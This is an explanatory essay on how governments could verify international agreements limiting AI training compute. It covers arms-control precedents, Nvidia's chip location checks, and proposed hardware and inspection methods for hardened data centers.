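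Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in early 1963 but could not agree on the number of inspections. The United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept three. That summer they settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests, so it needed no inspectors. Governments that could not agree on access to bunkers might similarly limit only what satellites can see, and leave unresolved what the chips are doing.

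The follower would also have to consider the terms fair. According to research cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, because Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China might object in the same way to a treaty that let each country protect a fixed share of its chips, because the United States has more chips and could therefore protect more of them.

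### What outsiders can check in late 2026

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has announced that it will require cloud companies outside the United States to run software that reports where their chips are and to accept visits to their sites (Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the software already covers 100,000 chips, but Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, estimates that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

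That may be enough to catch a smuggler who takes chips to another country. It would not show what the chips were computing, or whether they were in a bunker or an ordinary building next to it. A rival would also have to trust an American company's reports.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines six methods of checking how states use large numbers of chips. It finds that whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation. Security features in chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure power use could reveal much more, but a determined state could probably evade them until engineers solved several problems.

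| Method | Status in late 2026 | What it could show about a hardened site |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other intelligence | In use | Digging, power lines and cooling, but seldom what the chips are doing |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable with little preparation | Secret training, if someone who knows about it tells the truth |
| Location checks | Partly in use; Nvidia's wider requirement has no start date | The approximate location of registered chips |
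| Inspection by a rival | Familiar from arms control, but no government allows it at frontier AI data centers | The number of chips, their wiring and the power supply |
| Cable taps and power sensors | In development | Whether the chips are training or running models |
| Verification features in chips | Some security features exist; reliable verification does not | A detailed record of what each chip did |
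| Special hardware to hold weights | Proposed | Which models the site can run and who can use them |

Perrigo (2026) reports in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* that some engineers are working on the missing tools. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system in which cable taps would record the data passing between chips. The owner would keep the records and give the other side only a digital fingerprint of each one. The other side could later pick records at random, and a sealed computer would check them against their fingerprints and report only whether the owner had followed the rules.

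Cankaya wants the system to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors, and to be ready to install within weeks or months of a decision. Nobody has built the whole system yet. It would need guards, cameras and inspectors on site, because Cankaya does not expect seals alone to stop a capable government from tampering with the equipment.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a related idea, in which a data center with no outside network connection would release only short, verifiable statements about its work. This would suit a bunker that ran military models, since its owner would want to isolate it anyway. But David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, reviewed the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (December 2026) and judged that the technical tools are not ready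 for use. A treaty to pause training now would probably require governments to shut data centers down and rely on inspectors and satellites.

A state that wanted to reassure a rival today could therefore prove the size of a bunker more easily than its use. Burial could even help, because a site inside a mountain has few entrances. Under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles, American inspectors stood outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Inspectors at a tunnel entrance could similarly count the server racks going in and measure the power supply without seeing the models inside. Chips are much easier to hide than missiles, but anyone who smuggled in enough of them for a large training run would still have to power and cool them.
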